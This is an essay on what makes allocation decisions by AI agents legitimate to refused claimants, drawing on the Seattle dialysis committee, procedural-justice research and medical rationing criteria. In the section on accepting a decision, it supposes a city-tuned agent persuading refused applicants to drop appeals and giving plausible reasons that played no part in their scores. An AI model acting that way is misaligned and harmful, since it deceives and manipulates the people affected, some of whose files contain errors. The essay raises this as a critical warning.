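# What makes allocation decisions by AI agents legitimate to the people who lose out

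## Scarce goods, refused claimants and AI agents that decide

Allocation means deciding who gets a good, such as a donor organ, university place, research grant or public housing, when there is too little for everyone with a claim. Every such decision leaves some people with nothing. Public bodies and companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can read documents, hold a conversation and act on an organisation's behalf. The legitimacy of these decisions concerns whether the people who lose out accept the result and whether they have good reason to. These questions are much older than AI agents, and came up in Seattle in the early 1960s in a case that scholars often credit with starting modern bioethics.

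### The Seattle committee

In March 1960 a surgeon in Seattle sewed a U-shaped Teflon tube into the forearm of Clyde Shields, a machinist dying of kidney failure. The tube let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney every week without destroying blood vessels each time, which made a fatal disease treatable. But very few people could have the treatment. The dialysis centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010).

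The county medical society had patients chosen in two stages. A board of physicians screened out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and seven unpaid, anonymous citizens chose among those who remained. Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that the seven were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors who briefed them had almost no guidance to offer. "We really dumped it on them," one said later. On medical advice, the committee ruled out children and people over 45. It also ruled out everyone from outside Washington state, reasoning that the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. For the remaining candidates, it weighed age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

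Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The banker replied, in Sanford's telling, that both men had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden nobody. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half the committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman who was active in his church. It passed over the chemist, the accountant and a woman from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.

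Publication drew criticism of the committee. In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused it of measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" that had no room for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They allowed that wide discretion might have been defensible while dialysis was an experiment, but argued that once it worked, justice required an open and fair way of selecting patients. They did not know which criterion was best, but thought any of those they considered would be better than comparing people's social worth case by case. Alexander had already noticed that the comparisons could be arbitrary, since a patient's chances depended on who else was on the list that month. Alexander advised a future candidate to "father a great many children, then to throw away all his money", and to fall ill when few others were dying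 of the same disease.

The *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, recalls that Shaldon, a London doctor of the same period, thought long-term dialysis best suited patients with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. His preferences were much the same as those of the Seattle committee, so the committee's choices can't be blamed simply on its members being amateurs. Seattle probably took the criticism because its committee let a journalist see how it worked. Nobody ever solved the problem of how to choose between patients. The committee stopped selecting them in 1971, when there was finally enough money to treat everyone the doctors found eligible.

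A claimant is a person with a recognised claim to a share of the scarce good, and a refused claimant is one who does not get it. A criterion is a feature of claimants that may count in the choice, such as need or expected benefit. The procedure covers who decides, what information they use, and what chance claimants have to be heard. Sanders and Dukeminier objected to both the committee's criteria and its procedure, and Alexander's interviews show how odd the procedure was. For its first year the committee learned about each patient only from the patient's own physician. The state official on the committee complained that members were making life-or-death decisions on "a virtually intuitive basis". Committee members and patients did not know each other's names. The minister sometimes wondered what he would say to a man he had voted against, and decided he would explain his reasons, but the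 anonymity rules made such a meeting very unlikely.

### Forty grants and a hundred applicants

Suppose a city has 40 housing grants and 100 eligible applicants. An AI agent reads each applicant's form, letters and caseworker's notes, then scores the applicant's need. Twenty-five applicants score clearly above the cut and 30 clearly below it. The other 45 fall in a tie band, the range within which scores are too unreliable to show who has the stronger claim. If the agent read the same files again, an applicant in the band might move from 30th place to 60th.

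If the top 25 get grants, 15 grants remain for the 45 people in the band. Thirty of those 45 will be refused, as will the 30 people below the band. Half of the 60 refused claimants will therefore have lost to people whom the score cannot show to be needier.

The sixty could object on several grounds. Psychologists distinguish four kinds of fairness, because a person can be content with one and furious about another. A mother of two in the tie band who does not get a grant may complain about distributive fairness, or who gets what, because a couple in a dry flat received a grant while she and her children live in a damp basement. Procedural fairness concerns how the city reached its decision. If her file still showed wages from a job she lost in March, and nobody gave her a chance to correct it, she has a procedural complaint even if the right figure would have left her in the same position.

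Informational fairness concerns the explanation she receives afterwards. Telling her that 45 applicants scored too close together to rank, and how the city chose 15 of them, is much fairer in this sense than calling her application "unsuccessful". Interpersonal fairness concerns respect. The city fails to show her respect if she asks its chat assistant what happened and the reply implies that she exaggerated her eviction notice.

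Some reviews divide the field less finely. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), which covers three decades of research on fair procedure, treats respectful treatment as part of procedure, alongside voice, the chance to put one's case to the decider. The finer division is useful for AI agents because some of the four kinds are much easier to provide than others. The city cannot add a 41st grant, but it can send courteous, well-written letters for almost nothing.

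### What an agent adds to a formula

A city could rank its applicants without any AI by using a formula that gives a set number of points for each child, a set number for an eviction notice and a few for each year of waiting. Anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same total. The formula may be unjust, but a refused claimant can see what is in it and work out where she lost.

An agent starts from the file itself, so it can take account of circumstances that no table covers, such as a landlord cutting off the heating to force a family out. But the quality of the writing then also matters. Alexander saw this problem in Seattle, where physicians wrote up their own patients' cases: "Some doctors write better than others." A housing applicant with an articulate caseworker may look needier than a neighbour whose caseworker writes three lines.

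Free text also lets in features that nobody agreed to count. Religion was not on the Seattle committee's list of factors. It entered the discussion because a doctor had mentioned that one patient was active in church work, which the surgeon took as evidence of "character and moral strength". The patient got one of the two places. Part of the problem is that it is impossible to tell whether the remark made the difference. An AI agent can pick up a similar cue in any of a hundred files, and nobody will be able to tell from the score whether it did.

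An AI agent can also ask every applicant questions before the decision and answer theirs after it. A formula cannot ask the mother of two for her latest payslip, and the Seattle committee long avoided contact with patients for fear of raising false hopes. Such conversations could give claimants more voice than most public offices ever have. They also let the system that prepared the refusal try to persuade the person to accept it.

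The agent also works for its operator, the city, which wants few appeals and a scheme that closes on time. The firm that supplies the agent wants its contract renewed. A formula can also serve its owner's interests, but only through fixed weights that outsiders can check once they are published. By contrast, an operator can change an agent's instructions between applicants.

### Three recent uses

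AI decides more in some organisations than in others, and an organisation's own description may not show how much. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Two members of its admissions staff used to score each application essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if the scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) set out a new arrangement in which one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university says the model confirms a human score and makes no decisions, and admissions staff do still make every final decision. But the model's score helps determine which essays get a second human reading. If the first reader and the model are equally harsh, no second person reads the essay.

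The University of North Carolina seems to give AI a smaller part. Fortune (2025) quotes its admissions website, which the university updated after criticism, as saying that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts while trained people evaluate every application. Applicants can't tell from that description how much weight the data points carry. Juan Espinoza of Virginia Tech told Fortune that several colleges were interested in the technology but were waiting to see how the public reacted.

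AI played a more direct part in the cancellation of American humanities grants. Officials at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to help label projects as related to diversity, equity and inclusion when choosing which grants to cut. In April 2025 the administration announced that it was cancelling more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reports that the labelled projects included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The people affected lost grants they already had, which differs from being refused one in the first place. Officials, not the model, ended the grants, but the model's labels helped determine who lost them.

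In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the grant cancellations unconstitutional. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the government. She also found that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants.

### Accepting a decision and having reason to

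That last finding would stand even if every label had been accurate. People who lose out can ask whether a decision was correct and what right the decider had to make it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, addresses the second question, treating legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. On that account, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because performing well does not give it authority.

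In Abiri's view, good procedure alone does not make a decision-maker's power legitimate. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. Abiri grants that such a body can make the company's rulings less arbitrary, but it cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech. A housing agent run by an elected city council therefore starts with a stronger claim to legitimacy than one run by a private landlord, even if the two use identical software.

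Abiri's definition describes what is properly called perceived legitimacy, the belief among those affected that the decider had the right to decide and that the decision should be accepted. A decision has deserved legitimacy when a refused claimant has good reason to accept it, whether or not she does.

People can accept a decision without good reason, or reject one they have good reason to accept. Suppose the council publishes its criterion in advance, corrects the mother's income figure, and holds an honest draw among the 45 people in the tie band. She loses, and a neighbour tells her that the draw was fixed. She believes the neighbour and rejects the result, even though she has good reason to accept it.

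MacCoun describes the opposite case. In an American injury claim, the lawyers for both sides had agreed a settlement with a judge, without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on a robe, had her brought to an empty courtroom and seated her in the witness stand. She told her story, then agreed to the settlement. The terms may have been good, but the lawyers had worked them out before she spoke, and a hearing staged to win her consent gave her no reason to think them fair.

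Research on fair procedure, including many experiments, has found that people care a great deal about being heard and treated with dignity, even when they lose. This helps a divided society live with scarcity, but MacCoun warns that it also gives anyone who controls a scarce good an easy way to win acceptance for outcomes that may be unfair. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who wanted advice on making meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer clients would contest their claims, with no aim of improving the decisions themselves.

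One objection is that scholars have no business telling a contented person that she has been fooled. MacCoun concedes that the idea of "false consciousness", the old Marxist term for such mistakes, can sound elitist. Psychologists also tend to regard accepting what one cannot change as a sign of health. MacCoun's answer is that researchers should set aside their own views of a just outcome and compare what people believe about a procedure with what it actually did. If the plaintiff thought her testimony could alter the settlement, she was wrong about a fact, and one can say so without any theory of justice. This answer seems sound, but it covers only part of deserved legitimacy, because a claimant could understand a procedure perfectly and still be refused under an indefensible criterion.

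A persuasive AI agent makes the warning more pressing, mainly because it would need far fewer resources to hear each person. The judge had to find a courtroom and give up part of a day for one plaintiff. An agent could give each of the city's sixty refused claimants an hour of patient attention, in her own language, at any time of day and with access to every detail of her file, and it could do this after the decision was final. It could also give her a plausible reason for the refusal that had played no part in her score, and she would have little way to tell.

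The same agent could instead point out the error in the mother's file and help her write the appeal, and a council that cared about getting decisions right would want it to. But if the council counts a fall in appeals as success and adjusts the agent's wording accordingly, it will end up with wording that makes people give up, including those whose files contained errors.

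## How much a fair procedure changes for people who lose

The city has only 40 grants to give, so it can improve only the procedure for the other 60 applicants. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that the procedure matters a great deal to people who lose. Political scientists in Sweden later ran 27 experiments on public decisions and concluded that better procedures gain governments very little acceptance. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they often measured different things.

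### Control, rules and standing

The research began with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, who wanted to know which ways of settling a dispute people think are fair. They distinguished decision control, which is a say in the result, from process control, which is a say in what evidence and arguments the decider hears. Two people haggling over a price have both. In a trial with a lawyer on each side, the parties hand the decision to a judge but still run their own case. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to compare such procedures, described without labels like "judge" or "lawyer". A strong majority thought the trial with lawyers on each side was the fairest, and MacCoun reports the same result from European countries where judges do the investigating.

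An applicant for a housing grant has no decision control, but the city can give her some process control by letting her add to her file and respond to what other people have put in it.

People's views of a procedure also depend on whether they expect to win. *Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some students knew that the evidence favoured them, some knew that it favoured their opponent, and others did not know which side they would be on. Students with strong evidence were keener to put a third party in charge than those with weak evidence. Those who did not know their position preferred procedures they believed helped the weaker side, as long as both sides could speak. The researchers based this third group on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people choose rules as if they did not know their own place under them. Housing applicants are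 in roughly that position until the agent scores their files, so a city that wants to know which procedure they have good reason to accept should probably ask them before then.

Thibaut and Walker also thought that the right procedure depends on the dispute. As Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains, they separated disputes about truth from conflicts of interest, where the question is how to divide something justly. They wanted an investigator to control the evidence in disputes about truth, and the parties to control it in conflicts of interest. A housing refusal can involve both. Somebody can check whether the mother of two still earns the wages in her file. But deciding which 15 of the 45 people in the tie band should get the remaining grants is a conflict of interest, and more investigation may never settle it.

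MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly. But in Sevier's experiments, the public drew a similar line, seeing a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth and the punishment stage of a trial as mainly about a just allocation. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the dispute. By that reasoning, an applicant whose income figure is wrong needs someone to check it more than she needs a long and sympathetic hearing.

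In 1980 the psychologist Leventhal and two colleagues proposed six rules for a fair procedure. Deciders should:

- apply it consistently
- keep their own interests out of it
- use accurate information
- allow for corrections
- represent the interests of everyone concerned
- follow moral and ethical standards.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, also include clear reasons and respectful treatment, which later research added to the elements of a fair procedure. An AI agent can meet some of these standards easily because it doesn't get tired and has no relatives among the applicants. But an agent is not consistent if its scores change when it rereads a file, and it works for a council that wants few appeals.

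Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want process control because it helps them get a better result. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also look to a procedure for signs of their standing in a group they care about. According to Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), people look at whether the authority means well, weighs the facts without bias, and shows them the respect due to a full member. On this view, if the mother is refused rudely, she loses the grant and also takes the rudeness as a sign of her standing in the city.

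Several findings support Lind and Tyler. Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983), in *Decision control and process control*, put 119 students into what looked like a conflict with other students. Those with more control over the hearing thought it fairer, whether or not the decision was binding. If people valued that control only for its influence on the result, it should have mattered less to those who could reject the decision.

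MacCoun describes a New Jersey program that required non-binding arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000. The state hoped to clear its backlog of trials, but cases took longer. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have settled now took the hearing. They most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning. A city that offers every applicant a conversation with an agent should expect many of them to use it.

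### Procedure matters most after a bad result

Brockner and Wiesenfeld examined how procedures and results together affect people's reactions, using 45 separate samples that included litigants, workers who had survived layoffs and researchers whose articles a journal had rejected. Usually, the fairness of the procedure made more difference to people who got a bad result, and people reacted worst when a bad result followed an unfair procedure.

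Greenberg measured theft in one of the experiments. Students did a clerical task, and the experimenter paid some of them in proportion to their work and others less. He also varied how sound the method for setting pay was and how considerately he treated the students. Underpaid students stole the most when the method was poor, and also when the experimenter was insensitive. Considerate treatment could not have changed anyone's pay, so this is further evidence that people value fair treatment for more than the results it might bring them.

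Another study followed 173 employees of a manufacturer that had frozen pay for a year. Half of them attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. The hardship a person suffered was unrelated to their trust in the company among those who attended, but strongly related to it among those who did not.

The review gives good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not average the results, because the studies measured things as different as theft and job satisfaction. Their main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one important measure, and some found it on only a few. Trevino's research on employees disciplined by their bosses, for example, found it in five of 18 possible instances. A footnote lists several other studies that did not find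 this pattern, or found the opposite one. The pattern seems real, but it is less consistent than the figure of 45 samples might lead readers to expect.

Researchers have four explanations for it, which predict different things for housing applicants. Robert Folger argues that people resent a loss when they can easily imagine a better result and the procedure does not justify the one they got. The mother with the wrong wages in her file can imagine a better result very easily. A second explanation is that people value a fair procedure out of self-interest, because it promises them better results later. That could explain responses to the pay freeze, but the promise of later results gives little comfort to someone who will apply for a grant only once.

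Another explanation, from Lind and Tyler, is that people who feel secure in their standing mind a material loss less. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suspect that this effect is weaker for people whose basic economic needs are unmet, including many applicants for housing grants. Much of the research studied students and employees, so it may overstate how much a family living in a damp basement is consoled by being treated with dignity.

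The last explanation is that people who lose look for a cause to blame, and an unfair procedure gives them one. Brockner, Fishman and colleagues found support for this in three studies, reported in *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*. In two of them, employees reacted worse to a bad result when the procedure was unfair, and how much they blamed the authority helped explain why.

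Trust in the decider changes the pattern too. Across three studies in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship* (2015), Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found the usual pattern, an especially bad reaction to an unfair loss, only when people trusted the authority. When people did not trust it, they instead reacted especially well to winning fairly. In a city whose residents already distrust the council or its software, a fair procedure may therefore do more to please the 40 winners than to console the 60 people it refuses. In *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* (2000), Tyler, Lind and Huo found that people who accept wide gaps in power between authorities and those under them give more weight to the result and less to how the authority treats them.

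### Losing fairly can hurt more

In the studies so far, researchers mostly asked people what they thought of a decision or of those who made it. When researchers asked people what they thought of themselves, the pattern reversed. In an experiment by Schroth and Shah, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, students took a test of their managerial potential, then learned whether they had done well and whether the grading was fair. Good results raised self-esteem and bad ones lowered it, but the gap was much wider when the grading was fair.

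A student who fails an unfair test can blame the test rather than herself. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003), in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations*, confirmed that people use the fairness of a procedure to judge how far a result reflects on them. One of their four studies found both effects together, so a fair procedure can make the same person think better of the decider and worse of herself. *What fair procedures say about me*, a later paper, calls this lower self-evaluation the "reverse fair process effect". *When does high procedural fairness reduce self-evaluations* predicts that the effect will be strongest among people who focus on avoiding losses, because bad results mean more to them.

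How much a fair refusal damages a person's opinion of herself probably depends on what the decision measures. An applicant fairly refused by a university learns that readers judged her work and thought her essay was weaker than other people's. An applicant fairly refused a housing grant should learn only that other people needed it more. But if she had to describe her own need, she may well conclude that she described it badly, especially if an agent had asked her for more detail. The city won't see this in a survey about trust in the council or in the number of complaints, because the damage is to her opinion of herself.

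This means that people who seem content with a refusal can still have been hurt by it. It isn't a reason to keep procedures unfair so that people have something to blame.

### The Swedish experiments

The Swedish team thought that psychologists had blurred an important distinction between what deciders do and how fair people think it is. Research papers often use "procedural fairness" for both. The team set out to measure each, along with outcome favourability, which is how far a decision gives a person what they wanted. They also measured decision acceptance by asking people how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

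Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes (short written scenarios). In a typical one, people imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in its schools. They gave their own view, then learned what had been decided and whether experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum had made the decision.

The other nine comparisons took place in schools and used real money. Researchers gave each class about $290 on average and had it decide whether to donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party. The classes discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, then decided by a procedure the researchers had assigned at random. All nine comparisons came from only two rounds of fieldwork, with 698 pupils in 33 classes, so they are less independent than nine separate studies would be.

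The team's causal model has four main links:

- A: the actual procedure affects how fair people think it was.
- B: how fair people think it was affects whether they accept the decision.
- C: getting the result they wanted affects how fair people think the procedure was.
- D: getting the result they wanted affects acceptance directly.

A better procedure can increase acceptance only by making the decision seem fairer. A welcome result can do that too, but it also increases acceptance directly. The result can therefore have a larger total effect even when perceived fairness strongly affects acceptance and the procedure shapes it as much as the result does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the procedure and the result each have an effect of 0.2 on perceived fairness, perceived fairness has an effect of 0.5 on acceptance, and the result has a direct effect of 0.1 on acceptance. The procedure's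 total effect on acceptance is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the result's is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Perceived fairness was linked to acceptance in all 27 experiments, as psychologists would expect, and the actual procedure changed perceived fairness in 19. But in 25 of the 27, people also thought the procedure was fairer if they got the result they wanted, so losers rated the same procedure lower than winners did. Overall, whether people got the result they wanted had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did. This was true even when the experiments compared letting people vote with having officials decide for them, which is probably the biggest procedural change a government can offer. Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision rarely mattered.

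Another experiment, with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, used a live political dispute over whether municipalities should be able to ban begging. People thought a referendum was fairer than a council decision, but it did not make them measurably more willing to accept the result. Getting the result they wanted made them much more willing. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen also found in two survey experiments that a welcome result made a decision much more acceptable, while having influence over it generally did not.

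### How far the two sides disagree

Some of the most impressive evidence for procedure comes from surveys of people who have been through a real decision, but link C is a serious problem for it. MacCoun cites a study of people whose disputes went to non-binding arbitration in American federal courts. Their decision to accept the award was more closely tied to how fair they thought the procedure was (coefficient 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). The choice was real, money was at stake, and the researchers accounted for the size of the award. But the same award can please one person and disappoint another, depending on what they expected. Some of the 0.47 may therefore reflect disappointment with the result, reported as a complaint about the procedure.

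The same caution applies to a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How their employer treated them at the time of dismissal predicted whether they sued better than any other factor, including the money they stood to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that the poor treatment led to the lawsuits and not the other way round, but this is still weaker evidence than an experiment. The theft experiment and the pay-freeze workshops are stronger evidence because the researchers varied what happened to people.

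The Swedish results are limited because the team's model estimates a single effect of procedure for winners and losers together. If Brockner and Wiesenfeld are right that procedure matters more to losers, the effect on losers alone should be larger than that average. An allocator should care mostly about the losers, since the winners are unlikely to complain. Outcome favourability may well have twice the effect of procedure, but the city cannot give more people a favourable outcome.

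Most of the Swedish experiments also tested changes a housing office would never consider, such as replacing officials with a referendum. Only three varied the chance to speak or the neutrality of the people in charge. The team limits its conclusion to policies that affect many people at once and leaves open whether procedure matters more when an authority rules on one person's case, as with a building permit. A housing refusal is much closer to a building permit than to a ban on begging. That similarity helps the case for procedure only a little, because the team points out that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found that the result mattered far more than the procedure, although the researchers paid little attention to that finding.

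Strong moral views make a fair procedure matter less in both settings. MacCoun describes work by Linda Skitka in which people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair no matter how proper the trial had been. A housing applicant who believes that no child should sleep in a damp room may consider any refusal unfair, even if the city decided carefully.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about trust over time. The Swedish team accepts that fair arrangements may slowly build trust in an authority even if they don't reconcile people to a particular decision. *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013), an economic experiment, similarly found that people who could state their opinion beforehand treated the decider more kindly afterwards, whatever the decider chose. Political scientists have argued about whether fair treatment produces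 trust or trust makes treatment look fair. MacCoun thinks both are almost surely true.

What people say about a decision can also differ from what they do. In a Californian survey by Tyler and Huo, also in MacCoun's review, the coefficients linking trust in the authorities and fair treatment to acceptance of a decision were 0.46 and 0.32, but those for compliance were only 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo point out that fear of punishment can also make people comply. Housing applicants who are refused a grant have little to comply with beyond going without it, so the city would learn more from whether they correct their files, appeal or apply again.

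### What the city can expect to gain

If the city improves an already decent procedure, it should expect a small rise in acceptance among the 60 people it refuses, and perhaps more goodwill towards the council later. It has much more to gain from removing obvious unfairness, because people react worst when a bad result comes from an unfair procedure. Letting the mother correct her income figure probably matters more than adding a second friendly paragraph to every letter.

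Such changes take little money or effort. Brockner and Wiesenfeld recount how Winston Churchill signed Britain's declaration of war on Japan "your obedient servant". When people at home objected, he replied that "when you have to kill a man, it costs nothing to be polite". They wonder why so many organisations are rude to the people they disappoint. This may be partly because managers fear saying something that lawyers could use against them, and partly because keeping their distance may spare them guilt. An AI agent feels no such discomfort, although its operator's lawyers may still tell it to say very little.

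Treating people politely doesn't undo the harm of a decision that goes against them. Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn that a fair procedure usually reduces the effect of a bad result without removing it, and may do very little when the result is bad enough. They expect morale to collapse after even fair layoffs if the company gives the people it dismisses no practical support. A city that turns down a family facing eviction would do better to offer a few weeks of emergency rent than another conversation about the scoring.

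Surveys of acceptance also don't measure the best reason for a fair procedure, which is that it can make decisions more accurate. In most of these experiments the researchers fixed the results in advance, so nothing a participant said could improve them. In the city, what an applicant says can lead to a more accurate decision. If the mother's lost wages are removed from her file, she may move out of the tie band and into the top 25. Someone else then loses a grant and may be no happier about it than she would have been, but the grant goes to the person with the stronger claim.

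## Choosing criteria: need, benefit, age, waiting time and responsibility

Correcting the mother's income moves her up the list only because the city ranks people by need. If it ranked them by waiting time, the correction would not affect her place. A refused claimant can therefore object to the criterion itself, even if the agent applied it carefully.

Most of the detailed argument about criteria comes from medicine. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted eight simple principles into four groups:

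- treating people equally: a lottery, or first come, first served
- favouring the worst-off: the sickest first, or the youngest first
- maximising total benefit: saving the most lives, or the most years of life
- rewarding usefulness: what people will do for others, or what they have already done.

In 2020 Emanuel and other colleagues proposed the same four values for rationing care during the covid-19 pandemic, according to *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons.

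Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it includes something that shouldn't count. An allocator can combine insufficient principles, but a flawed one will distort any system that includes it. They also argue that doctors can't choose between patients on purely medical grounds. A doctor can estimate how long a transplant would keep someone alive, but whether those years should give that patient priority is a value judgment. An AI agent's need score likewise depends on somebody's view of what counts as need.

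### Need

The usual argument for helping the neediest first is that they are the worst off and will suffer most if refused. Emergency rooms treat the sickest first, but Persad and colleagues think this rule is inherently flawed when a treatment stays scarce. Someone with a slowly worsening liver disease can lose out to a patient who is acutely ill today, then become just as ill when no liver is available. The rule also ignores how much a transplant would help, and it rewards looking sick. Some American transplant centres temporarily altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to get them organs.

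A tenant who has kept up her rent by skipping meals could make the same complaint if she loses to someone with an eviction notice, since she may have one herself by spring. The best reply to her depends on whether the city will have more grants to give. Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, accepts that sickest-first allocation can make sense when scarcity is short-lived. If more grants will arrive in six months, the city can deal with the most urgent cases now and come back to her. If there will never be more than these 40, it should consider her risk over the next few years as well as her situation today.

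### Expected benefit

Ranking by benefit means comparing how much the good would help each person. In its simplest form, this means saving as many lives as possible. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought this followed from treating people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Another philosopher, Frances Kamm, argued that tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a larger group would treat the group as if it were a single person.

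Counting years of life is more contentious. A hospital might have to choose between saving one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would live another ten years each. Treating the older patients would save the most lives, but treating the younger one would save 60 years of life rather than 30. Persad and colleagues think both considerations matter and admit it is unclear how to weigh them.

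Someone who is denied treatment because he would benefit less can object that he lost because his condition was so bad, which seemed to be the reason for helping him. The reply is that the treatment would do more for someone else who also needs it. This is persuasive when one patient would gain a few weeks of life and the other several decades, but much less so when the forecasts are close.

*Just Resource Allocation?*, by Kube, Das and colleagues, examines this conflict in services for homeless households. The researchers used records from St. Louis to build a model that predicted how likely a household was to need homeless services again within two years. For each household, it made one prediction for a place in transitional housing, which offers a stable home and support for an extended period, and another for a place in an emergency shelter. The researchers then showed people pairs of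 households, described only by these predictions, and asked which should get the one place in transitional housing. Of the 179 people given no instructions about whom to favour, 94 mostly chose the household less likely to need services again if it got transitional housing. Another 67 mostly chose the household more likely to need them again if it went to a shelter, and 18 fitted neither pattern.

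Almost two-thirds of participants who had seen predictions of outcomes earlier in the study favoured the better outcome, compared with about a third of those who had not. If a city's agent puts a forecast at the top of every file, this may therefore change what officials think the grants are for.

In a hypothetical case, two people apply to a city for a housing grant. A man leaving hospital after a long psychiatric illness has an 80% chance of becoming homeless within two years without a grant and a 60% chance with one. A mother of two has a 40% chance without a grant and a 10% chance with one. The man ranks first by need because his risk without a grant is higher. The mother ranks first by outcome, because she is much more likely to stay housed with a grant, and by gain, because a grant cuts her risk by 30 percentage points and his by 20.

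Suppose the city also offered him weekly visits from a support worker, and the visits and the grant together cut his risk to 45%. His gain would rise to 35 points, which is more than hers, though she would still have the better outcome. A city that ranks people by "benefit" should say whether it means gain or outcome. Gain is easier to defend, since ranking by outcome alone could give grants to people who would have managed without one.

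### The objection of disabled people

The man leaving hospital could also say that ranking by benefit penalises him for his illness. Disabled people raised this objection to many plans for rationing ventilators during the pandemic. *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* describes a 2010 document from Alabama that said people with "severe mental retardation" might be poor candidates for a ventilator. An advocacy group filed a complaint about the document in March 2020.

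NICE, the British body that issues treatment guidance, advised doctors to use a frailty scale. People score worse on it if they have difficulty moving or need help with daily tasks. As *Frailty Triage* explains, someone with a stable muscle or joint condition may need such help without the general loss of bodily reserve that makes frail patients likely to die. NICE amended its guidance after disability groups objected and some began a legal challenge.

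Better predictions could fix mistakes like that one, but not the problem with quality-of-life measures. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, by multiplying each year of life by a figure for its quality. Persad and colleagues cite a British measure that rates life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85, so ten such years count as 8.5 years in perfect health. If two patients would live equally long, a hospital that simply maximised QALYs would save the one without the impairment first. Yet someone who has adapted to using a wheelchair may value another year of life as much as anyone else. Persad and colleagues conclude that people, rather than QALYs, deserve equal treatment.

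An accurate forecast of survival is harder to reject. Some disabled patients are less likely to survive, and the best reply to them is that the hospital judges everybody by whether the treatment will work. But whether it works can depend on how much help the hospital is willing to give. *Valuing lives*, an analysis of American disability law, considers patients who need longer on a ventilator because of a disability. They can plausibly argue that the extra time is a reasonable adjustment that gives them the same benefit as other people, although the argument weakens as the time they need grows. The man leaving hospital could ask for support visits on the same grounds, before the city ranks him on how well he would do without them.

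Many hospitals left disabled patients without that protection. *No protocol and no liability* cites a survey of American ventilator policies in which only 26.9% specified that disability should not determine the decision, and 38.5% gave lower priority to people who would need more care. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* warns that vague phrases such as "poor long-term prognosis" leave room for medical professionals' prejudices against disabled and older people. An instruction to an AI agent to consider "likely benefit" would be just as vague.

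### Age and waiting time

Age can count because younger patients usually have more years to gain. Persad and colleagues prefer the fairness argument that someone who dies at 20 has had much less life than someone who dies at 70. Their complete lives system combines priority for the young with prognosis, saving the most lives, and lotteries between people with roughly equal claims. It gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. Infants rank lower because adolescents have formed plans for their lives, and other people have spent years raising and educating them.

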